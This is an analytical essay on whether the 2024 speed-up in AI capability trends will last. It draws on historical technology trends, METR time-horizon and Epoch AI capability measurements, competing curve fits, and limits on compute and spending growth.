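Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI system. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. By late 2017, it had grown about 300,000-fold. A later addition to the post put the doubling time before 2012 at around two years. OpenAI argued that nobody should be confident the new pace would end soon, though it did not claim the pace would last indefinitely.

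The rapid growth in training compute ended almost at once. The last system in the original sample was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. By the estimates of the time, GPT-3, OpenAI's own large language model of 2020, used only about twice as much compute. At the earlier pace, compute would have grown more than 400-fold in those two and a half years.

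*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) used a larger sample of 123 notable systems. In that sample, training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from then on. Sevilla and colleagues treated the largest models since late 2015 as a separate group, whose compute doubled about every ten months. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months.

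The 3.4-month doubling time was partly a product of the sample, because OpenAI fitted its trend line to a small number of record-setting systems, ending with an exceptional one. But growth never returned to a doubling every 20 months or two years. The apparent burst was a faster steady rate, overestimated from only a few data points.

The cost of continuing the trend was easy to calculate in 2018. OpenAI thought that the largest training runs then used hardware worth less than $10 million. If compute grew 11.5-fold a year and each dollar bought about 35% more compute annually, hardware spending had to grow 8.5-fold a year. Starting from $5 million in 2017, a single run would have needed hardware worth more than $200 billion by 2022. These costs rule out doubling compute every 3.4 months for more than a few years, but they don't rule out doubling it every five months, which requires spending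 to grow less than fourfold a year.

### Moore's law and solar modules

Forecasters have also mistakenly predicted limits to trends that lasted. In 1972 the engineers Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that transistors of the usual type could not shrink much below a quarter of a micrometre. Chip makers went below that size in the late 1990s. The number of transistors per chip doubled every two years and one month on average between Intel's first microprocessor of 1971, which had 2,300, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023.

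Moore's law survived because engineers kept changing what earlier forecasters had assumed was fixed. They replaced aluminium wiring with copper and silicon dioxide insulation with other materials, and from 2011 they sold chips whose transistors stood up from the surface instead of lying flat. They also used shorter and shorter wavelengths of light to print finer patterns. Rising sales paid for the factories and for more research, and a shared industry plan let equipment makers know years in advance what chip makers would need.

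Many of the successors were visible beforehand. A group at Berkeley built upright transistors in the late 1990s, more than ten years before Intel sold them. A forecaster who asked whether a working replacement existed in a laboratory would have done better than one who calculated the limits of the current design. That forecaster would also have been right about clock speeds, because in 2001 no laboratory had a manufacturable transistor that switched at much lower voltages without leaking.

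The price of solar modules has fallen even more persistently, from about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019 after inflation, an average of about 12% a year. From about 2004 to 2008, however, prices stopped falling, and from a price chart alone it seemed they would fall no further. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere had raised demand faster than suppliers could expand production of purified silicon, whose price rose more than tenfold.

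But the cost of making silicon had not risen as much as its price, and the high profits attracted new producers. When their plants opened, module prices fell by roughly three quarters in four years. Anyone who examined the cause of the pause would have seen that it was temporary, and the same method can identify a burst that will fade.

Energy modellers remained too cautious even after that. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) compared 2,905 projections of solar costs for the decade from 2010. On average the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none by more than 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

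The decline in solar panel prices had several causes. Manufacturers made cells more efficient, cut thinner slices of silicon, wasted less of it and built larger factories. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues studied prices from 1980 to 2012 and found that higher efficiency, the most important of these causes, accounted for only about a quarter of the fall. When one source of savings ran out, others were still available. Governments also contributed by subsidizing early demand that would not have existed at market prices.

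Both records are strong evidence against declaring a trend over just because one method is near its limit. They are weaker evidence that a *speed-up* will last, because the trends that lasted mostly advanced at a fairly steady rate. Moore's law even slowed early on. In 1965 Gordon Moore expected the number of components per chip to double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years.

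### What larger samples show

These examples are famous because of how they ended, so counting them would be a poor way to estimate how often speed-ups last. Larger collections of technologies reduce this problem, but their compilers also had to choose what to include.

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies in 2013. They fitted each formula to the early part of a series and compared its forecasts with what came later. Moore's law, in the general sense that costs fall by a constant percentage per year, did almost as well as the most accurate formula, which was Wright's law:

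cost = a · Q^(−b)

Here Q is the total number of units ever produced, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of Q reduces the cost by the same percentage. If Q grows exponentially, the two laws make the same forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that in practice the two laws' forecasts mostly miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

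Under Wright's law, progress can speed up if total production grows faster. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by 8% a year when total production grows by 30% a year, and by 14% when it grows by 60%. The faster fall would last only as long as the faster growth, and no market can grow by 60% a year for long. Nagy's sample doesn't show that production causes the fall, because cheaper products also sell better, which could produce the same pattern.

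Forecasts made in this way become less accurate the further ahead they extend. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a result that the square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by 2.5% for each further year ahead. If this error starts near zero, doubling the time ahead roughly quadruples the logarithmic error.

Farmer and Lafond worked out why in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), using data on 53 technologies. In their model the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks do not cancel out later. In the simplest version, a forecaster estimates the average from m past yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error is

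K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true average, and it is the larger of the two once τ exceeds m. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically miss (one standard error) if K were 0.15, meaning shocks of about 15% a year.

| Years ahead | Average estimated from 5 changes | Average estimated from 30 changes |
|---|---|---|
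| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows for correlation between shocks in consecutive years, which widens the forecast errors further. A speed-up is recent by definition, so a forecaster who relies on it always has only a few years of data (a small m) from which to estimate the trend.

Under the same assumptions, luck can easily look like acceleration. With shocks of 15% a year, the five-year average has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. A technology whose true rate is 10% a year would therefore seem to improve by 20% a year or more in about one of every fifteen five-year periods. Among 53 such technologies, three or four would appear to have doubled their pace at any given time, and people would write mostly about those.

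The model assumes that each technology improves at one constant average rate, so its estimates of forecast error apply only if that rate never changes. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, so their sample leaves out some trends that stalled.

Long records show that information technology has accelerated over a century or more. In 2011, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant growth rate in all six, while growth with shrinking doubling times fitted the data. This may not help in judging a speed-up of two or three years, because a long acceleration can contain many short bursts and pauses. Information technology may also be unusual. In 2015, Christopher Benson and Christopher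 Magee found yearly improvement rates from 3% to 65% across 28 fields, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017).

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, comes closest of any survey to counting speed-ups. The group looked for discontinuities, meaning sudden gains worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and found 88 in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. In 12 of the trends, at least one gain was worth more than a century of progress and stood out clearly from the earlier record. The group deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these shares as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

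AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* also notes that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. It infers that a sudden jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, jumps and faster rates are less separate in practice than in the four invented growth patterns.

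AI Impacts gives rates before and after the change for five trends. The last column adds what happened next.

| Trend | Old rate | New rate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years | Lasted until at least 1800, when the data end |
| Intensity of the brightest artificial light | 0.5% a year | 90% a year | Lasted about 65 years |
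| Highest temperature of a superconductor | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | Hardly any rise at normal pressure in the thirty years after 1993 |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | About 600 mph by 1965, then only 763 mph by 1997 and no higher since |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | No faster jet record since 1976 |

Two of these speed-ups lasted for generations and three faded. Physicists followed the first lasers with several new ways of concentrating light into shorter pulses, whereas heat, cost and a lack of customers held back faster aircraft. This contrast fits the histories of computing and sequencing. But five trends are far too few to estimate how often speed-ups last, and AI Impacts selected them from a list of likely jumps.

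In some older examples, progress stopped completely after a burst. The record height for a structure rose from 5 metres to 13 over about seven thousand years, and then five Egyptian pyramids raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

The size of British warships grew along a hyperbola that, if extended, would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858, Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades, as AI Impacts notes. The curve fit past growth well, as did the hyperbola fitted to world population, but it could not be used to predict that a much larger ship would lose money.

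None of these studies gives the share of speed-ups that lasted. Nagy and colleagues, like Farmer and Lafond, measured how well a constant rate predicts costs, and AI Impacts counted changes of rate without recording how long the new rates held. To find the share, researchers would have to choose technologies without knowing their histories, identify each speed-up using only the data available at the time, and check whether growth was still faster than before the speed-up five or ten years later. Until someone does this, forecasters can cite real precedents for starting from either a 30% or a 60% chance that an acceleration will last.

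## What AI capability measurements show

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index both began to rise faster in 2024. The METR series is longer, and it is easier to check because METR has measured many of the same AI models on two sets of tasks.

### The speed-up since 2024

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) replaced METR's first set of 170 tasks with a suite of 228. The number of tasks that should take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how long the time horizon at 50% success took to double, with uncertainty ranges where METR gives them.

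| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 on | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the long-run figure in the last column combines old results with new ones. In the later periods, the new tasks alone made the trend steeper, because they lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the drop in doubling time from 109 days to 89 depends on which tasks METR chose. But even on the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 is little more than half the long-run figure.

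The speed-up looked smaller while it was happening. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Those figures implied that progress had become about 50% faster, mostly in 2025. Adding a few more models and a new suite then increased the estimated speed-up and moved its start back to 2024. The date and size of a recent break in a trend are therefore much less certain than the break itself.

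METR also found a mistake that had inflated its newest time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%. METR's program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too shallow and so moved the 50% crossing to longer tasks for strong models (METR 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). Removing the penalty in March 2026 cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

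This correction hardly changes the trend. GPT-4o (May 2024) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) were released about 560 days apart. Doubling every 89 days over that period gives 6.3 doublings, or an 80-fold rise. Cutting the last value by 20% removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. The doubling time would return to 196 days only if METR had overstated Opus 4.5's horizon elevenfold relative to GPT-4o's.

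Errors in the human times matter even less for the trend, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026). METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for small samples, failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. This moved the horizons a good deal, and counting failed attempts alone raised them by 28–47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error shared by all horizons leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because METR would then understate the length of those tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

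The ECI is a second measure, based on many more benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it estimated that the score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows only one clear change of pace, in 2024.

More recent evidence is less uniform. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic found that the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate otherwise stayed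 the same.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks estimated to take humans far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Taken literally, exponential improvement would fit a faster but steady growth rate better than a continuing acceleration. But journalists often call any steep rise exponential, so this description is weak evidence for either.

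### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Someone who compares doubling times before and after a chosen date may have picked the date to suit the argument. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI used a stricter test, fitting eight curves to the early part of each series and scoring them on how well they predicted the later part. In the formulas, y is the capability score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

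| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two lines | a separate a + bt for reasoning models and for others | A jump, a new constant pace, or both |
| Line with at most one break | a + bt, with b changing once | One change of pace, at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount every year |
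| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Pace rises at a constant percentage rate |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in written steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematical ability that Epoch AI built from several tests, and results from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the earliest data, compared its forecast with all later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors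 over the first six months of each forecast.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record, another kept the main numbered releases of three companies, and two tracked the best available score day by day. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Three of the four measures had sped up since 2023, and the two-line curve predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On METR's scale, a speedup of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months to between 2.3 and 3.5 months, a range that includes METR's figure of 89 days (about 2.9 months).

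Of the four growth patterns, this is a one-time jump followed by a faster steady rate. It is good evidence against a jump alone, since the new line would then run parallel to the old one. But the two-line curve had an advantage over the other curves, which used only the release date. It also used whether each later model was a reasoning model, and Epoch AI already knew when it designed the test that reasoning models had done well.

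Epoch AI could not rule out curves on which the pace keeps rising. It repeated its ranking of the curves many times with a little of the data left out, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of those repeats. Several such curves qualified for each measure. Six months is too short to distinguish them from a straight line, as in the invented example of four growth patterns.

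The test provides even less evidence about a temporary burst. None of the eight candidate curves rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again, as a burst would. By April 2026 there were only about nineteen months of results from reasoning models, and a burst that had not yet ended would have looked the same as a faster steady rate.

A single line fitted the WeirdML results best. Models taking this test have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why the pace did not change. The result may also mean little, because the series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

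Models that must answer without written-out reasoning also improve more slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies METR's time-horizon idea to 43 benchmarks that allow no such reasoning (CoT, or "chain of thought"). GPT-5.5 answers half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and the horizon for frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the levels are not comparable. But doubling once a year is slower than even METR's long-run trend, which supports Epoch AI's view that the speed-up came from reasoning and the changes that arrived with it. These included more computing power spent on each answer and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success.

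### An S-curve with a ceiling near three and a half hours

METR rejects an S-curve for its series because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, reached a different result from nearly the same data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

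Much of this result comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. On the old suite, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has one of 173 minutes. With squared error, a curve that puts GPT-4 at zero misses by 5.4 minutes, which counts the same as a 3% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On a logarithmic scale, the first error would be infinite and the second negligible.

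The logistic curve therefore needs to fit only the newest models closely. From o1-preview on, their horizons rose by a similar number of minutes each month, as in the middle of an S-curve. The logistic curve's mean squared error is 27 square minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error. They also tested both curves on the data used to fit them. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

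Later measurements allow a direct test of the curve's ceiling, which is twice its level at the inflection point in June 2025. The nearest models on either side of that date are OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109. This puts the curve at about 100 minutes at the inflection point and its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

One result was already above that ceiling when the paper appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results page on 19 December 2025, according to the page's update log. The model's horizon on the old suite was 289 minutes. The uncertainty range started at 110 minutes, so this result alone could not refute the curve, but the fit did not include it.

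Later models were measured on the new suite, so the S-curve's ceiling of three and a half hours has to be adjusted for comparison. The largest upward revision between the suites was 55%, for GPT-5, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives a little over five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours, but this alone is not conclusive because the lower end of its range is about five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, was at least 16 hours, three times the adjusted ceiling. These results do not fit an S-curve that levels off at either the original or the adjusted ceiling.

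Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which reasoning multiplies the abilities of an underlying language model:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here h is the horizon, b the base ability and r the reasoning ability. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The fit put the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, growth in reasoning replaced growth in base ability as the latter faded, and growth will stop unless developers find another advance of similar importance.

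The paper proves a theorem about a simpler version of its model, which multiplies together k identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first all k factors grow exponentially, so the product's growth rate is k times that of a single factor. The growth rate falls each time a factor levels off, and growth ends when the last one does. A series of S-curves can therefore sustain growth for a long time, but the theorem does not explain a speed-up, because the percentage growth rate never rises in this version.

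The fitted model can produce a temporary burst because of the 1 inside the brackets. While γ₂r is much smaller than 1, the bracket stays close to 1 and improvements in reasoning barely change the horizon. Once γ₂r is large, every doubling of reasoning ability nearly doubles the horizon. The horizon's growth therefore accelerates when reasoning begins to matter and slows when reasoning nears its ceiling. This pattern fits the record up to late 2025 reasonably well.

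This model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025, doubling every 196 days gives about 6.4 hours by July, or 10 hours with the same allowance for the new suite. Mythos Preview exceeded both figures in May, so the fitted version was also too low, even before its predicted plateau.

The results of 2026 rule out one specific early plateau, but a later one is harder to rule out. A new fit could move reasoning's inflection point to 2027 and raise the ceiling, just as early fits in other fields kept placing the inflection point near the present. The data used here are not enough to locate a later plateau.

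### Minutes that differ in difficulty

METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In the simpler of their two versions, the chance p that a model succeeds at a task of length t follows

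log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability, β is a constant shared by all models, and f converts the length of a task into its difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as longer tasks never became easier.

They found that difficulty rises steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, where a model needs only a little more ability to handle much longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. On all twelve scores they calculated, the curve with the bend also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line. Most of this improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

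In METR's figures, the horizon grew more slowly across the flat range than after it, so the flat range doesn't explain the speed-up. In the rounded values that Lee gives, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Crossing the flat range therefore took 21 months, or about 190 days per doubling. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes within another year, at about 118 days per doubling, even though each doubling beyond the flat range requires a larger gain in ability. If doublings in the flat range required little gain in ability, early progress in ability was even slower than the horizon suggests, and the later speed-up was larger.

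A second result from Nguyen and Fithian supports the shape of METR's curve. They plotted each model's ability α directly, rescaled to match METR's scale, and the two series were almost identical (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR estimates each horizon from performance on all tasks and fits a straight line through the flat range. In effect, its published horizons measure ability, even where they poorly estimate the length of task a model can do.

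Adding a fixed amount to α multiplies a model's odds of success on any given task by a fixed factor, as with a chess rating. We can therefore describe the speed-up without referring to human time. Since 2024, the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks have been rising faster than before.

The finding is a bigger concern for future measurements. No task in METR's January suite takes longer than 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If week-long tasks prove hardly harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement could move the horizon from a day to a week, which would look like an acceleration on the chart. If difficulty instead rose faster with length than before, progress would appear to slow. METR could detect either change by checking the relationship between length and difficulty whenever it adds longer tasks.

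### Four trajectories through the same data

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) examines how much can be inferred about the future from the record. Moss used a single statistical model to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks, the ability of the AI models and the growth of that ability over time. Moss tested four shapes for this growth: a straight line (which means exponential growth of the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the data from the new suite about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Some forecasters use 125 years as a threshold for fully automated programming.

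| Growth of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

For the nearer target, the three rising curves differ by ten months, which is less than the uncertainty range of any one of them. They differ far more for the distant target, and the curve that levels off differs from all three for both targets. The choice of curve therefore matters most for the forecasts that cannot be checked against the data. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it.

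This does not cast doubt on the speed-up in 2024. The new suite begins with GPT-4, so most of Moss's data come from the period of faster growth. When Moss added the older results, the combined series had a visible kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and smooth curves fit it poorly. Moss thought that two straight lines joined around the time of o1 would fit better, which is close to what Epoch AI found. Replying to the post, Thomas Kwa of METR guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the full period since 2019.

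Moss raises a different problem with METR's horizons at 80% success and estimates that they are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and obtained 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the two models treated tasks with only estimated human times differently. The disagreement about the level of the horizon is large. In Moss's calculations, however, the stricter definition of 80% success doesn't change how fast the horizon grows, though it delays the point at which AI can do month-long tasks by 11 to 20 months, depending on the trajectory.

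Together, Moss and Epoch AI provide strong evidence that growth sped up around 2024, but very little evidence about whether the new rate was still rising, steady or beginning to fall by early 2026.

### Measurements near the end of the task list

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. The suite had 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. Lee reports an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

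Near this limit, better performance can lower a model's measured horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails at very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and keeps it above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier.

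A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon considerably. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a small group of machine-learning research tasks. Developers might have trained their models on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found the scores legitimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by only 5–10%.

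The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimates, because when estimates are noisy, the highest ones are disproportionately overestimates. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% was possible.

Running a model on the same task many times does little to narrow the range of uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at one task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent observations, and narrowing the range would require more long tasks.

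Most of these problems make the newest horizons too high and so exaggerate the recent pace, but they cannot account for the speed-up since 2024. Even if the correct value for Opus 4.5 were 60% lower and the value for GPT-4o needed no correction, the doubling time between them would still be about 112 days.

It is less clear whether growth changed again after 2025. In METR (2026), a January note on the limits of the measure, Kwa writes that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The higher figure is nearly double the lower, a difference equal to almost three months of progress at the faster rate. Errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller, because the same odd tasks tend to affect all of them.

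Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after about ten weeks. From a starting point of 320 minutes, the faster trend would have brought the horizon to roughly 9.5 hours in that time, and the old seven-month trend would have brought it to about 7. The measured horizon was 12 hours, higher than either forecast, which led some observers to see a new acceleration. But the measurement's uncertainty range includes both forecasts, so the result cannot show that the faster trend continued, let alone that progress accelerated again.

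Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence on that point. METR's estimate for it, published in May 2026, was at least 16 hours, while the old trend would have reached less than 10 hours by then. A return to the old rate at the end of 2025 is therefore unlikely. But when METR added Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The true value could be 17 hours or 60, so the estimate is compatible with either steady growth or a sharp acceleration.

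The ECI has no such upper limit and covers the following months, when it rose at the same pace as before. Converting its scores into task lengths is less reliable, though, because a conversion estimated from older models may not hold for newer ones.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Almost all the evidence for a speed-up comes from programming and mathematics. Both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an answer is right. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated where success is harder to verify.

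METR found that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and operating it were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. This alone does not contradict the speed-up, because horizons in other fields followed similar exponential trends from lower starting points.

The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff rated the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that models were still weak at such work in late 2026, but a single measurement cannot show how fast they are improving. If METR repeats the same tasks with later models, it will have a first measure of whether judgment is improving at the faster rate too.

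The only evidence on growth over time in more realistic work comes from inside companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with data OpenAI released about its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend implied. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly misrepresent both current ability and its growth.

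Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, and the tasks were not fixed. People tend to give a system vaguer and harder work when they find that it has improved, which holds its success rate down. Even so, the comparison is useful because better curve fitting cannot show whether a trend in well-defined programming tasks extends to research as a whole. Several analyses support using the doubling time since 2024 for those programming tasks. Applying it to all research assumes that the same speed-up happened there, and OpenAI's data are evidence against that assumption.

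## Whether money, computing power and new training methods can sustain the pace

The capability measurements show that progress sped up in 2024, but not whether it can stay that fast. Budgets, chip sales and power supplies sometimes indicate this in advance. A speed-up is a temporary burst if it comes from an input that companies cannot keep increasing at the same rate for long, however smooth the capability curve looks.

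Suppose better methods double a system's capability once a year, and each tenfold increase in an input such as computing power doubles it again. While companies increase that input tenfold a year, capability doubles twice a year. If they later manage only a threefold increase a year, the input adds about half a doubling, and capability doubles about one and a half times a year.

An input that has grown at a steady rate for years can keep a trend going, and the trend can end when that input reaches its limit. But the input cannot by itself explain why growth became faster.

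### Computing power and the money behind it

Total computing power is a poor explanation for the speed-up of 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, well below the 3.4-month doubling that OpenAI estimated in 2018. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the more recent speed-up at Anthropic.

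Growth in computing power still supports the whole trend, but it cannot continue at these rates. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips doubles every year. A run that needs 3% of new chips today would need all of them in about five years. Developers can gain some time by running chips for longer or using them more efficiently.

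Spending has a similar limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The United States produces roughly $31 trillion a year. The number of years until these four companies would spend that much is

ln(31,000 / 725) / ln(1.77) ≈ 6.6

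At this rate of growth, spending would pass a tenth of US output in about two and a half years. Not all of the money goes to AI, but counting only half of it would postpone that date by just 1.2 years. By this calculation, that growth could continue for another two years but not another seven.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly, because each dollar buys more computation every year. If a dollar buys 35% more computation each year and spending grows 77% a year, computing power grows 2.4-fold a year, close to the rate Epoch AI measured. If spending grew only 10% a year, computing power would still grow about 1.5-fold a year.

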